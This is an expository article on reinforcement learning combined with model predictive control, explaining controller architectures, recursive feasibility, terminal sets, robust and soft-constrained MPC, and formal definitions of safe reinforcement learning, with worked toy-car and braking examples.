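# Reinforcement learning inside a model-based control loop and the meaning of "safe"

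## What are the parts of the control loop, and where does the learning sit?

Model predictive control (MPC) runs a machine or an industrial process by planning ahead with a mathematical model, carrying out the first step of the plan, and then planning again. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Many engineers now combine the two, and they often call the result safe because they expect the MPC to enforce its limits whatever the agent does. Whether that reasoning holds depends first on how the parts connect.

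Take a car that has to follow a painted line. The car is the plant, meaning the physical system under control. Its state is the set of numbers that describe its situation well enough to predict what it will do next: its distance from the line, its heading, its speed. The input is whatever the controller can set, here the steering and the throttle. Sensors measure the state, the controller computes an input from it, the car moves, and the sensors measure again, many times a second. This circle is the feedback loop. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write it in a general form:

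$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k, r_k), \qquad g(x_k, u_k) \le 0.$$

Here $k$ counts time steps, $x$ is the state, $u$ is the input, $w$ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and $r$ is the reference, which for the car is the line. The function $\pi$ is the controller, or policy. The function $g$ collects the constraints, which for the car are that it must stay on the road and that its steering angle is limited.

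A toy version of the car, simple enough to work through by hand, leaves out heading and speed. The distance from the line in metres is $e$, and the input $u$ is the sideways shift during one step, so $e_{k+1} = e_k + u_k$. The road ends one metre to either side of the line, and the steering can shift the car by at most 0.3 metres per step.

### Planning and learning

At every step, an MPC solves an optimisation problem to find the sequence of inputs over the next $N$ steps, the horizon, that minimises a cost while keeping the predicted states and inputs within the constraints. Hoffmann's tutorial slides, *Markov Decision Processes* (2026), summarise the routine as "plan, act, repeat". The controller applies only the first input and discards the rest, because the next measurement will show how far off the prediction was.

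For the toy car, look just one step ahead and use the cost

$$q\,(e+u)^2 + r\,u^2 .$$

The weight $q$ penalises distance from the line, and the weight $r$ (no longer the reference) penalises steering. Without constraints, the best input is $u = -qe/(q+r)$. Suppose the car is 0.8 metres off the line. With $q=1$ and $r=3$, the MPC shifts it back by 0.2 metres. With $q=3$ and $r=1$, the formula gives 0.6 metres, but the steering limit restricts the shift to 0.3 metres. The weights therefore determine how hard the car steers, within the limits set by the constraints. The weights and constraints are controller parameters, the numbers that define the MPC problem, as are the horizon, the safety margins and the coefficients of the model.

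A reinforcement-learning agent chooses actions without solving such a problem. It observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward, and over many repetitions adjusts its policy to raise the discounted sum $R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The policy is usually a neural network. In the common actor-critic designs, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow an action, and training shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. Most training happens in a simulator. On the road, the trained policy network turns a measurement into an action in one quick pass.

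Combining MPC with reinforcement learning is attractive because each has strengths the other lacks. MPC includes limits directly in its optimisation and has a developed theory of stability, but it needs a model that a solver can handle and must compute while the plant is running. A reinforcement learning agent can learn from messy simulators and odd rewards, and it responds quickly, but it tends to behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), collects direct comparisons of the two methods. MPC usually performed better when the model was known, though sometimes only slightly. Its costs were under 4% lower in two energy-system studies and 16% lower in one on building temperature. When the model was poor, some studies found reinforcement learning better, but they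 compared it with MPC designs that made no special provision for model error.

Combining a network with MPC also takes more computing time. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap with Online Planning* (Reiter, Scaramuzza and Geles, 2026) describes a racing-drone controller in which a network sets the MPC's cost function. Even with a two-step horizon, the controller took about 11 hours to train and 13.5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 21 minutes and half a millisecond for a network alone. However, it kept flying when the drone's mass differed by up to 30% from its training value, conditions in which the network alone failed.

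### Four places for the agent

An agent can choose the MPC's parameters. On the toy car, it would output $q$ and $r$ based on the situation, and the MPC would then compute the steering. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated full-scale racing cars. Its network takes the car's current situation, a preview of the track and a record of recent tracking errors, and outputs a new set of cost weights. The MPC holds those weights constant over its planning horizon, solves its problem, and sends the first input to the car. The model and the constraints never change. The MPC therefore determines the final input, and the agent can influence the car only by changing the weights the MPC uses to choose among the inputs its constraints allow.

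Reiter and colleagues describe the MPC and the plant together as a new environment in which the agent's actions are the MPC parameters. The learning algorithm does not see the control inputs that the MPC sends to the plant. With this setup, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be used without differentiating through the solver, but the agent may have to choose far more parameters than the plant has inputs.

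Supplying a reference is a close cousin. Here the agent tells the MPC where to go, perhaps to drive half a metre left of the line before a bend, and the MPC works out how. Again the MPC computes the final input. Suppose the agent of the toy car asks for a position 1.5 metres from the line, which is off the road. From 0.8 metres, with $q=3$ and $r=1$, the MPC would like to move 0.525 metres towards that target. The steering limit allows 0.3 and the road edge allows 0.2, so the car moves 0.2 metres and stops exactly at the edge. (A real car would arrive there with sideways speed. Whether an acceptable plan still exists one step later is the question of recursive feasibility, and the toy model is too simple to raise it.)

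Engineers also use the reverse order, under a confusingly similar name. Here the MPC is the "reference generator", which plans a trajectory that the agent tries to track. *Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mentions a legged-robot controller of this kind, whose policy learned to follow the states and footholds that an MPC had predicted. In this arrangement the agent's output drives the machine, and nothing forces that output to satisfy the constraints in the MPC's plan.

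In the third placement, the agent proposes an input and a safety filter checks it. If the filter can certify the input as safe, it passes the input on unchanged. Otherwise it changes the input, typically to the nearest one it can certify. If the toy car's agent proposes a shift of 0.3 metres outwards from 0.8, a filter that accounts for the road edge cuts the shift to 0.2. The filter determines the final input, but if the agent is well behaved, the filter leaves the proposal unchanged on most steps. Many such filters are themselves MPC problems whose cost is the distance from the proposed input.

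The fourth placement puts the agent beside the MPC. Both compute an input from the same measurement, and the sum goes to the plant, so neither alone determines the plant's input. Jeon and colleagues built such a controller for the MIT Humanoid, a robot weighing about 25 kilograms. A hundred times a second, the MPC computes torques (turning forces) for the joints, and a network computes corrections to them. The software scales the corrections, adds them to the MPC's torques and sends the total to the motors.

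### Why a correction in parallel can undo the constraints

Adding an agent's correction to the MPC's output can drive the toy car off the road. At 0.8 metres from the line, with $q=1$ and $r=3$, the MPC returns $u=-0.2$, which would bring the car to 0.6. If the agent adds $+0.5$, the total input is $+0.3$ and the car ends up at 1.1 metres, off the road. The MPC solved its problem correctly, but the car received a different input. Clipping the sum to the steering range would not help, because 0.3 is already inside that range. The violated limit is on the state, so checking it requires predicting where the input leads.

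Reiter and colleagues give the same reason when they list potentially unsafe actions as the disadvantage of the parallel design. On the humanoid, Jeon and colleagues found that the learned torques generally opposed the MPC's, most of all shortly before a foot was due to touch down. But the correction can also prevent failures. In simulation, at a commanded 2.25 metres per second with a sharp turn, the MPC alone failed because the robot's limbs collided, while the corrected version kept its balance. Self-collision was awkward to write into the MPC as a constraint, but the agent had learned from the reward to avoid it. The correction therefore made the robot better at staying upright, but engineers could no longer argue that the MPC's constraints limit what the motors do. They could restore that argument by capping the correction and having the MPC plan with a margin for it, as robust MPC does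 for any bounded disturbance.

A component that computes the final input enforces only the limits it contains. Reiter, Romero and Scaramuzza (2026) acknowledge in *Toward Safe and Trustworthy Aerial Robotics Through Hybrid MPC–RL* that their racing drone's MPC constrains the inputs but not the state, and they consider state constraints essential for safety. A car with that kind of MPC would never turn its wheels too far, but it could still drive off the road.

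### The survey's classification

Reiter and colleagues sort the designs by how a network enters the MPC problem. The controller parameters are $\phi$, the current state is $s$, and $z$ contains the planned states and inputs, which the solver chooses.

- In the integrated architecture $\phi$ depends on both $s$ and $z$. The network sits inside the optimisation, for instance as the prediction model, and the solver has to evaluate it again and again during its search. This is flexible and hard to solve.
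- In the hierarchical architecture $\phi$ depends on $s$ alone. The network runs once, before the solver starts, and hands over a set of numbers, so the problem is no harder to solve than before.
- In the parallel architecture the network leaves the MPC problem alone and corrects its result.
- In the parameterised architecture $\phi$ is constant. Learning has tuned the numbers, but they do not respond to the state.

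Choosing weights and supplying references are both hierarchical, since a reference is also a parameter of the cost. Zarrouki and colleagues classify their own racing controller as hierarchical. Safety filters don't fit the scheme, and the survey treats them separately, as postprocessing of a policy. A later lecture with the survey's title, *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reinhardt and Hoffmann, 2025), adds an "algorithmic" architecture, in which a network helps the solver, for example by giving it a good starting guess.

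### Frozen agents and agents that keep learning

"The agent adapts the controller" can mean that the agent adjusts the controller's settings or that the agent itself is still learning. In the racing work of Zarrouki and colleagues, the network computes new cost weights as the car drives, both in training and in deployment. The two phases differ only in whether the network's own coefficients change. After training, these coefficients are frozen, so the same observation gives the same cost weights, but the cost weights still change because the observation does. The observation includes recent tracking errors, so a frozen agent can respond to a slippery road in a way that looks like learning.

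An agent that keeps learning in operation changes the rule itself, so the same observation may give different weights on Friday than on Monday. A test of Monday's car is then at best indirect evidence about Friday's. A frozen agent may be complicated, but it gives engineers a fixed object to examine. The simplest case is a frozen agent in the parameterised architecture, because the deployed controller is then an ordinary MPC with constant parameters, and the usual analysis applies directly.

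Learning also involves exploration, which means deliberately trying actions that the current policy would not choose. If the algorithm explores by perturbing the MPC's parameters, the MPC still computes the final input, but adding noise to the MPC's output makes a hierarchical design behave like a parallel one during training. Reiter and colleagues trained their racing-drone controller with noise added after the MPC, and they list the weak safety argument among the controller's limitations.

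### The question of inheritance

Suppose an engineer has proved that an MPC with fixed parameters keeps a car on the road, and an agent then starts changing those parameters. The new system inherits this guarantee if the car stays on the road for every sequence of parameters the agent can choose, whether the agent has trained for a month or outputs random numbers. Claiming inheritance is therefore a strong claim, and a valuable one if true, because nobody would need to understand the network to trust the guarantee.

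Published views differ on whether a controller keeps its guarantees when part of it is learned. Schoellig and colleagues say that model-free reinforcement learning has no intrinsic guarantee, but they describe controllers with a few parameters tuned by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a small number of trials, as having "properties inherited from the controller structure". Zarrouki and colleagues note that many applications fix the model and the constraints to preserve safety guarantees, which leaves the cost to be adapted. But Reinhardt and Hoffmann say the drawback of the hierarchical architecture is that MPC theory may not hold.

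The toy car suggests how both can be right. With $q=1$, a car that starts 0.8 metres from the line converges to it for any fixed positive $r$. If an agent instead varies the weight, choosing $r = 3, 8, 15, 24$ and so on (each one less than a square number), the car moves to 0.6 metres, then 0.53, 0.5 and 0.48, and settles 0.4 metres from the line without ever breaking a constraint. Zarrouki and colleagues impose upper and lower bounds on the weights, which rule out this failure for this car.

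## What does model predictive control guarantee, and on what conditions?

The toy car that settled 0.4 metres from its line stayed on the road but never reached its target. Respecting the constraints and settling at the target are different properties, and control engineers prove them with different arguments. Both arguments start from the optimisation problem that the MPC solves at every step. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, a graduate textbook, set it out in essentially this form:

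$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \;\; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i,u_i) \;+\; V_f(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = x,\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in\mathbb{X},\quad u_i\in\mathbb{U},\quad x_N\in\mathbb{X}_f .$$

The measured state is $x$, and $x_0,\dots,x_N$ are the states in the plan. The model $f$ has no disturbance term, which makes this the "nominal" version of MPC. The stage cost $\ell$ penalizes each step of the plan, typically for the squared distance from the target and the squared input. The sets $\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ contain the permitted states and inputs.

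Two terms deal with what happens after the plan ends. The terminal cost $V_f$ stands in for the cost beyond the end of the plan. Reiter and colleagues note that a good terminal cost allows a shorter horizon, and that many designers set it to zero when the horizon is long because it then matters less. The plan must end in the terminal set $\mathbb{X}_f$, and the constraint guarantee depends on this requirement.

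### A feasible plan that ends in a crash

A car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall 8 metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Its MPC plans one second ahead and constrains the car to stay short of the wall, but has no terminal set. Full braking for one second carries the car $10 - \tfrac12\cdot 5 = 7.5$ metres and leaves it moving at 5 m/s. This plan satisfies every constraint, so the solver returns it as feasible.

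But stopping from 10 m/s takes $10^2/(2\cdot 5) = 10$ metres. The car will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s, a tenth of a second after the plan ends, and no controller can prevent it.

Suppose the MPC replans every tenth of a second and the car brakes as hard as it can throughout. The second problem still has a solution, with 2.5 centimetres to spare. The third has none, because even full braking would take the car 8.4 metres from its starting point by the end of the new plan. The general reason, according to Schoellig and colleagues, is that some states satisfy every constraint but still lead to a violation whatever the controller does next.

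The remedy is a condition on the end of the plan. Write $p$ for the distance travelled and $v$ for the speed, and require the final position plus the stopping distance to fall short of the wall:

$$p_N + \frac{v_N^2}{2\cdot 5} \le 8 .$$

Full braking gives $7.5 + 2.5 = 10$, and gentler braking gives more, so the problem has no solution at the first step, which is correct. The terminal condition can't save this car, but because of the shape of the set, it does keep a car that starts further back from ever getting into the same situation.

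Under full braking, $p + v^2/10$ stays constant until the car stops, and the brakes then hold it still. A car that satisfies the terminal condition can therefore keep satisfying it forever. This makes the set of states that satisfy the condition control invariant, which means that for every state $x$ in the set, some permitted input $u$ leads to a next state $f(x,u)$ that is also in the set. The set of all positions short of the wall, at any speed, is not control invariant, as the crash shows.

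Engineers have some freedom in choosing the terminal set. A simple option is to make every plan end at standstill. A car at rest short of the wall can stay there, so this set is invariant too. However, the brakes can reduce speed by only 5 m/s in one second, so at 10 m/s an MPC with this terminal set and a one-second horizon would find no solution, even with the wall a kilometre away. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, explains that a smaller terminal set shrinks the set of states from which the problem has a solution, and that the largest possible invariant set maximises it. For the braking car, the stopping-distance condition describes that largest invariant set. With it as the terminal set, a longer horizon might give a smoother stop but would not add any states from which the problem has a solution.

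### The shifted plan

Recursive feasibility means that if the MPC problem has a solution now, it has one at every later step. The proof is short. Suppose the current solution has inputs $u_0^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*$ and states $x_0^*,\dots,x_N^*$. The controller applies $u_0^*$. If the model is exact, the plant moves to $x_1^*$, and the controller has to solve a new problem from there. Drop the first input of the old plan, keep the rest, and add one input at the end:

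$$\tilde u = (u_1^*,\; u_2^*,\;\dots,\;u_{N-1}^*,\; u_f).$$

The retained inputs take the plant through the states $x_2^*,\dots,x_N^*$, which all satisfy the constraints of the old problem. The last state, $x_N^*$, lies in the terminal set. Because that set is invariant, some permitted input $u_f$ keeps the plant inside it. The shifted plan therefore satisfies every constraint of the new problem, including the terminal one. So the new problem has at least one solution, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Each state the plant reaches belongs to a plan that satisfies the constraints, so the plant satisfies them too.

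With the wall at 12 metres and a plan of two half-second steps, the braking car can brake at 5 m/s² and then at 2.5 m/s². At the end of the plan it has travelled 7.8 metres and is moving at 6.25 m/s. It needs another 3.9 metres to stop, for a total of 11.7 metres, which is just short of the wall. Half a second later, the shifted plan keeps the 2.5 m/s² step and adds one at 5 m/s². It ends with the car at 10.3 metres, moving at 3.75 m/s, and the total with stopping distance is again 11.7 metres. The MPC may well find a better plan, but this one is always available as a fallback.

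This proof does not use the cost function. It holds whether the solver minimises fuel, discomfort or anything else, and even if the solver minimises nothing and returns any plan that satisfies the constraints. This makes it plausible that an agent could adjust the cost weights without causing constraint violations. The proof does use the model, the constraints and the terminal set, and it assumes that they are the same at both steps.

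### Why the cost matters for stability

Even with recursive feasibility, the car might never settle at its target. To show that it does, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. Rawlings and colleagues compare it to the energy of a mechanical system that friction brings to rest. A natural candidate in MPC is the optimal cost $V_N(x)$, the smallest value the MPC problem can reach from the state $x$.

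Whether $V_N$ really falls depends on how the terminal cost fits the stage cost. The usual condition is that for every $x$ in the terminal set there is a permitted input $u$ that keeps the state in the set and satisfies

$$V_f(f(x,u)) - V_f(x) \le -\ell(x,u).$$

From every state in the terminal set, there must be a step that lowers the terminal cost by at least that step's stage cost.

Now compare the shifted plan with the old one. It saves the stage cost of the first step, $\ell(x,u_0^*)$. It adds the stage cost of one new step at the end, and it replaces the old terminal cost with the terminal cost one step further on. The condition ensures that these last two changes together add nothing. So the shifted plan costs at most $V_N(x) - \ell(x,u_0^*)$. The new optimal plan costs no more than the shifted one, which gives, with $x^+$ for the next state,

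$$V_N(x^+) \le V_N(x) - \ell(x,u_0^*).$$

If the stage cost is positive everywhere except at the target and grows with distance from it, the optimal cost keeps falling until the state gets there. (Rawlings and colleagues also need $V_N$ to be small near the target, so that a small initial error cannot cause a large excursion.)

In the toy car example, suppose the controller has a one-step horizon, a stage cost of $e^2+u^2$, a terminal cost of $2e^2$, and a terminal set that extends 0.6 metres to either side of the line. Within that set, the car can always halve its distance from the line, because it needs to move at most 0.3 metres. Halving the distance lowers the terminal cost by $1.5e^2$, while the stage cost is only $1.25e^2$, so the condition holds. Starting at 0.8 metres, the car moves to 0.5, 0.2 and then 0.07 metres. The optimal cost is 1.23 at 0.8 metres, 0.42 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0.2,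 and each drop exceeds the stage cost of the step that produced it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails with the terminal cost $e^2$, but Rawlings and colleagues work through nearly the same system with a terminal cost of that kind and a two-step horizon, and the state still converges. So an MPC that the theorem doesn't cover may still behave well, but the engineer has to show that some other way.

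Unlike the feasibility proof, this proof depends on the cost function and requires it to stay the same from step to step, because the inequality compares two values of one function. If all the weights are tripled after the car's first step, the second optimal cost is 1.26 instead of 0.42. That is higher than the previous 1.23, although the car has moved closer to the line. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost, so the car steers exactly as it would have without the change, but the proof no longer applies. But when the steering weight grew from step to step while the other weight stayed fixed, the car did stop short of the line.

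Economic MPC, which is used in industry, can satisfy its constraints without keeping the plant at a steady state. Its stage cost measures money, such as the price of raw materials less the value of the product, rather than distance from a target. Rawlings and colleagues analyse a version in which every plan must end at a chosen steady operating point. They show that the long-run average cost is no worse than that of operating steadily at that point. The constraints also hold, because the shifted-plan argument still applies. But the optimal cost no longer has to fall at each step. For some nonlinear plants, cycling is cheaper than steady operation, so a controller that minimises cost will push the plant away from a steady state it could have held.

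The stability argument holds even if the solver is imperfect. According to Rawlings and colleagues, each new plan only has to satisfy the constraints and have an objective value no higher than that of the shifted previous plan, with a further condition near the target. A solver that runs out of time can return the shifted plan.

### Disturbances and margins

The guarantees so far assume that the next state matches the prediction. Wind, worn tyres and sensor errors all break that assumption. Rawlings and colleagues warn that such uncertainty "may destroy this important property", meaning recursive feasibility. Nominal MPC often copes with small errors, and researchers have developed theory on this inherent robustness, but guaranteeing that the constraints hold under a known range of disturbances calls for robust MPC.

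Take the system

$$x^+ = x + u + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.1, \qquad x \le 1 .$$

A nominal MPC ignores $w$ and may plan to arrive exactly at 1. If the disturbance is then 0.1, the state reaches 1.1. A robust MPC must choose $u$ so that $x+u+w\le 1$ for every possible $w$. The worst case is $w=0.1$, so the planned state $x+u$ must be at most 0.9. Engineers call this constraint tightening. The real limit is still 1, and the margin of 0.1 leaves room for the disturbance.

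If the MPC plans several steps ahead with a fixed list of inputs, the disturbances add up, and the limit on the planned state falls to 0.8 after two steps, 0.7 after three and zero after ten. These limits are far too cautious, because the controller will measure each deviation and correct it. Tube MPC builds this correction into the prediction. It plans a central path and adds a simple feedback rule that pulls the real state back towards the path, so that the state stays within a tube around it. In this example, the rule can cancel each deviation one step after it appears, so the deviation never exceeds 0.1 and the limit stays at 0.9 however far ahead the MPC looks. If the rule corrects only half the deviation per step, the tube widens to 0.2 and the limit drops to 0.8.

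The correction also uses some of the available input. If the input is limited to 0.3 in either direction and the correction can need 0.1, the central plan can use only 0.2. If the input were limited to 0.05, the actuator would be weaker than the disturbance, and no choice of margin could provide a guarantee. A disturbance of 0.1 at every step would push the state up faster than the controller could pull it back, and the state would eventually pass 1.

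Gros and Zanon (2020), in *Learning for MPC with Stability & Safety Guarantees*, state the general version of the guarantee. At each step, their robust MPC predicts a set containing every state the disturbance could lead to, rather than the single state predicted by nominal MPC. Every predicted set must lie inside the constraints, and the last must also lie inside a terminal set that is invariant despite the disturbance. The guarantee holds for the real plant if, for every state and input, the predicted set contains every state the plant could reach.

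Measurement alone cannot confirm that last condition. A single transition outside the predicted set refutes it, but even a thousand transitions inside are only evidence in its favour. Gros and Zanon therefore treat safety as a probability given what is known about the plant. The policy is at least as likely to be safe as the disturbance set is to be large enough. This seems the right way to read any robust guarantee, because the mathematics that follows from an assumption such as $|w|\le 0.1$ is certain and only the bound itself is in doubt.

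Robustness also makes MPC harder to use in practice. In *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, Mayne (2015) suggested that some research proposals were too complex and computationally demanding for the process industries, which he described as the largest user of MPC.

### Soft constraints and missing terminal sets

An MPC with hard constraints has an awkward failure. If a disturbance pushes the state somewhere from which no plan satisfies all the constraints, the solver returns nothing, and the plant still needs an input. Many practical controllers avoid this by softening the constraints. They replace $g(x_i,u_i)\le 0$ with

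$$g(x_i,u_i)\le \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \ge 0,$$

and add a penalty such as $\lambda_1\varepsilon_i+\lambda_2\varepsilon_i^2$ to the cost for each step. The slack $\varepsilon_i$ is the amount by which the plan breaks the limit, and the solver chooses it along with the inputs. If the linear penalty is large enough, then in well-behaved (convex) problems the plan uses slack only when the hard problem has no solution.

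Rawlings and colleagues explain why implementers often soften the state constraints but keep the input constraints hard. Input limits are usually physical. A valve, for example, cannot open further than fully open. State limits usually express what the engineer wants, and a disturbance can make them impossible to satisfy.

In the braking-car example, the hard problem had no solution 0.2 seconds after the start. The soft version has one, in which the car ends the plan 0.4 metres beyond the wall. As long as the input limits can be met, a problem with soft state constraints and no terminal set is feasible from every state, so recursive feasibility holds trivially and no longer rules out a crash. Whether the car stays short of the wall now depends on the penalty, which is part of the cost, so the constraints and the cost are no longer cleanly separated as they were in the shifted-plan proof.

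Many controllers also leave out the terminal set. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, counts MPC with neither terminal constraints nor terminal costs as one of two widely used variants. Stability can then come from a long enough horizon. Suppose that for some number $c$, the optimal cost of the problem is never more than $c$ times the cheapest possible single stage cost from the same state, whatever the horizon. Grüne's formula then reduces to

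$$\alpha = 1-\frac{(c-1)^N}{c^{\,N-1}-(c-1)^{N-1}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the stage cost by which the optimal cost is sure to fall at each step. The state converges if $\alpha$ is positive. For $c=2$ that takes a horizon of three steps, and for $c=5$ it takes nine.

Constraint satisfaction is harder to guarantee without a terminal set. Grüne explains that the most direct way is to assume that the constraint set itself is invariant, but this assumption is very difficult to check in general and is false for the braking car. A long horizon can also help. If the car never exceeds 10 m/s, a horizon slightly longer than the two seconds it needs to stop can replace the terminal set, because every plan then has to leave room for the whole stop. A one-second horizon without a terminal set does not ensure this. An MPC controller's guarantees therefore depend on its horizon, its terminal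 set and which of its constraints are hard.

### The premises

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, names disturbances, estimation errors, changing constraints and incomplete solves as things that can break the shifted-plan argument. Each of them contradicts a premise of the proof. For the constraints to hold at every step, all of the following have to be true:

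- The MPC problem has a solution at the first step.
- The controller has the true state, or an estimate whose error the margins cover.
- The plant moves to the predicted state, or in robust MPC to a state inside the predicted set.
- The terminal set lies inside the constraints and is invariant under the permitted inputs, despite any disturbance the design allows for.
- The constraints are hard, and they describe the actual hazard.
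- The model, the constraints and the terminal set stay the same from one step to the next.
- The solver delivers a plan that satisfies the constraints before the input is due, and the plant receives the first input of that plan unaltered.

The nominal stability proof needs these and three more:

- The stage cost is zero at the target and grows with distance from it.
- The terminal cost satisfies the decrease condition inside the terminal set.
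- The cost function stays the same from one step to the next, and each new plan costs no more than the shifted old one.

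## What does "safe reinforcement learning" mean in control?

When all its premises hold, the shifted-plan proof shows that the plant stays within its constraints at every step. Researchers who call an agent safe often mean something weaker. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defined the field as learning policies that maximise expected reward in problems where "it is important to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", during learning, deployment or both. That definition covers an agent that never leaves the road, but also one that leaves it a few hundred times while learning and then performs reasonably well. It is useful for deciding which papers belong in a survey, but an engineer can't use it to predict what a particular agent will do.

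For methods with explicit constraints, García and Fernández give a formula:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad h_i \le \alpha_i \;\text{ for every } i .$$

Here $R$ is the discounted sum of rewards, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs that the policy $\pi$ produces. Each $h_i$ is a quantity that depends on the policy, and $\alpha_i$ is its limit. The meaning of "safe" depends on the choice of $h_i$. In some of the work García and Fernández survey, $h_i$ is the variance of $R$, so an agent counts as safe if it earns about the same reward on every run. A car that hit the wall the same way every time would satisfy that constraint. They consider such measures unsuitable for most risky domains.

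### Budgets, probabilities and hard limits

A more useful choice is to give each step a safety cost $c(x,u)$, for instance 1 if the car is off the road and 0 if it is on it, and to limit the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma_c^{\,k}\, c(x_k,u_k)\Big] \le d .$$

The run lasts until step $T$, the budget is $d$, and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for safety costs. A reinforcement-learning problem with such a budget is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Without the constraint, it is a Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent's problem in terms of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action.

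The budget applies to an average, so 99 runs with no violations and one run with 100 violations count as one violation per run. Discounting weakens the constraint further. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a crash at step 500 counts as only 0.0066, so a policy that crashes at that step on every run stays within a budget of 0.01.

Chance constraints limit the probability of a violation, and they come in two versions that look almost alike. With $g(x,u)\le 0$ as the plant's constraints, the per-step version is

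$$\Pr\big(g(x_k,u_k)\le 0\big)\ge p \quad\text{for every } k,$$

and the whole-trajectory version, or joint chance constraint, is

$$\Pr\big(g(x_k,u_k)\le 0 \;\text{ for every } k\big)\ge p .$$

A per-step probabilistic constraint requires $g(x_k,u_k)\le 0$ to hold with high probability at each step. A whole-trajectory constraint requires a high probability that it holds at every step of the run, which is much harder to achieve. A hard constraint requires it to hold at every step for any disturbance within the assumed range.

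Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort these ideas into three levels. Level III, the strongest, covers hard constraints, and level II covers per-step chance constraints. Level I covers methods that only encourage constraint satisfaction, either by limiting expected cost or by allowing slack with a penalty. Many practical MPCs use the same kind of slack, so an MPC with soft state constraints is at level I for those constraints even without a learning agent. Brunke and colleagues note that engineers often mix levels, with hard constraints on the inputs and soft ones on the states.

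Brunke and colleagues define their levels for a task of fixed length, so "every step" covers only the steps before the task ends. The braking car that was bound to hit the wall a tenth of a second after its one-second plan would satisfy even level III if the task ended after one second. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, call a system safe only if it never enters the unsafe set, however long it runs. They establish this with an invariant set, as MPC does with its terminal set.

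### A thousand steps

Suppose an agent breaks a constraint with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of what happened before, and a run has 1,000 steps. At ten steps per second, that is less than two minutes of driving. The expected number of violations is $1000\times 0.001 = 1$. The probability of a run without any is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37 .$$

Whether this agent counts as safe depends on the definition. In the table, $V$ is the number of steps in a run that break the constraint.

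| Requirement | Formula | Does the agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| At most one violation per run on average | $\mathbb{E}[V]\le 1$ | Yes, the average is 1 |
| 99.9% probability at each step | $\Pr(g_k\le 0)\ge 0.999$ for every $k$ | Yes |
| At most one violation in every run | $\Pr(V\le 1)=1$ | No, about 26% of runs have two or more |
| 99% probability for the whole run | $\Pr(V=0)\ge 0.99$ | No, the figure is 37% |
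| No violations | $V=0$ in every run | No |

The 37% figure assumes that violations at different steps are independent. If each run instead contains exactly one violation, at a random step, the average is still one per run and each step is still 99.9% safe, but no run is clean. If one run in a thousand has a violation at every step and the rest have none, both numbers are again the same, but 99.9% of runs are clean. An engineer who knows only that an agent meets the first two requirements in the table therefore knows almost nothing about how many runs will be clean.

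A tighter budget does give a guarantee. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality), and here that sum is the expected number of violations:

$$\Pr(V\ge 1)\;\le\;\sum_{k}\Pr(\text{violation at step } k)\;=\;\mathbb{E}[V].$$

Limiting the expected number of violations to 0.01 per run thus ensures that at least 99% of runs are clean, whether or not the violations are independent. In the example, that means an average probability of one in 100,000 per step instead of one in 1,000. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to prove that an expected-cost budget can serve as a cautious substitute for a whole-trajectory chance constraint. The proof requires $\gamma_c=1$, because a discounted sum undercounts late violations.

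Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations and show that several are special cases of others. A total budget, for example, can become a limit at every step if the agent keeps account of what it has left. Without discounting, the remaining budget $\eta$ follows

$$\eta_0 = d, \qquad \eta_{k+1}=\eta_k - c(x_k,u_k), \qquad c(x_k,u_k)\le\eta_k .$$

If a car may leave the road on at most three steps and has already done so on two, it may do so on only one more. After that, it may not leave the road at all. By tracking the remaining budget in this way, Wachi and colleagues convert budgets on average cost into per-step limits on average cost, and budgets that must hold in every run into per-step limits that must hold with probability one. These limits have to vary over time because they depend on how much cost the agent has already incurred. A limit on average cost, however, rules out violations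 with probability one only if it is zero, because costs are never negative.

### Provable safety and its model

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses "provably safe" only for methods with hard guarantees during both training and operation. This excludes methods that only verify a policy after training.

Krasowski and colleagues use a verification function $\varphi(x,u)$, which equals 1 if the verifier has shown the input $u$ to be safe in the state $x$, and 0 otherwise. An input counts as verified only if every state it can lead to satisfies the safety requirements and has another verified input available. If the plant starts in a state with a verified input, applying that input therefore leads to a state with another, and the argument repeats at each step, as in the shifted-plan proof. The last step of a finite run is an exception, since it needs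 no further verified input. The verifier may reject harmless inputs, but it must never accept a dangerous one.

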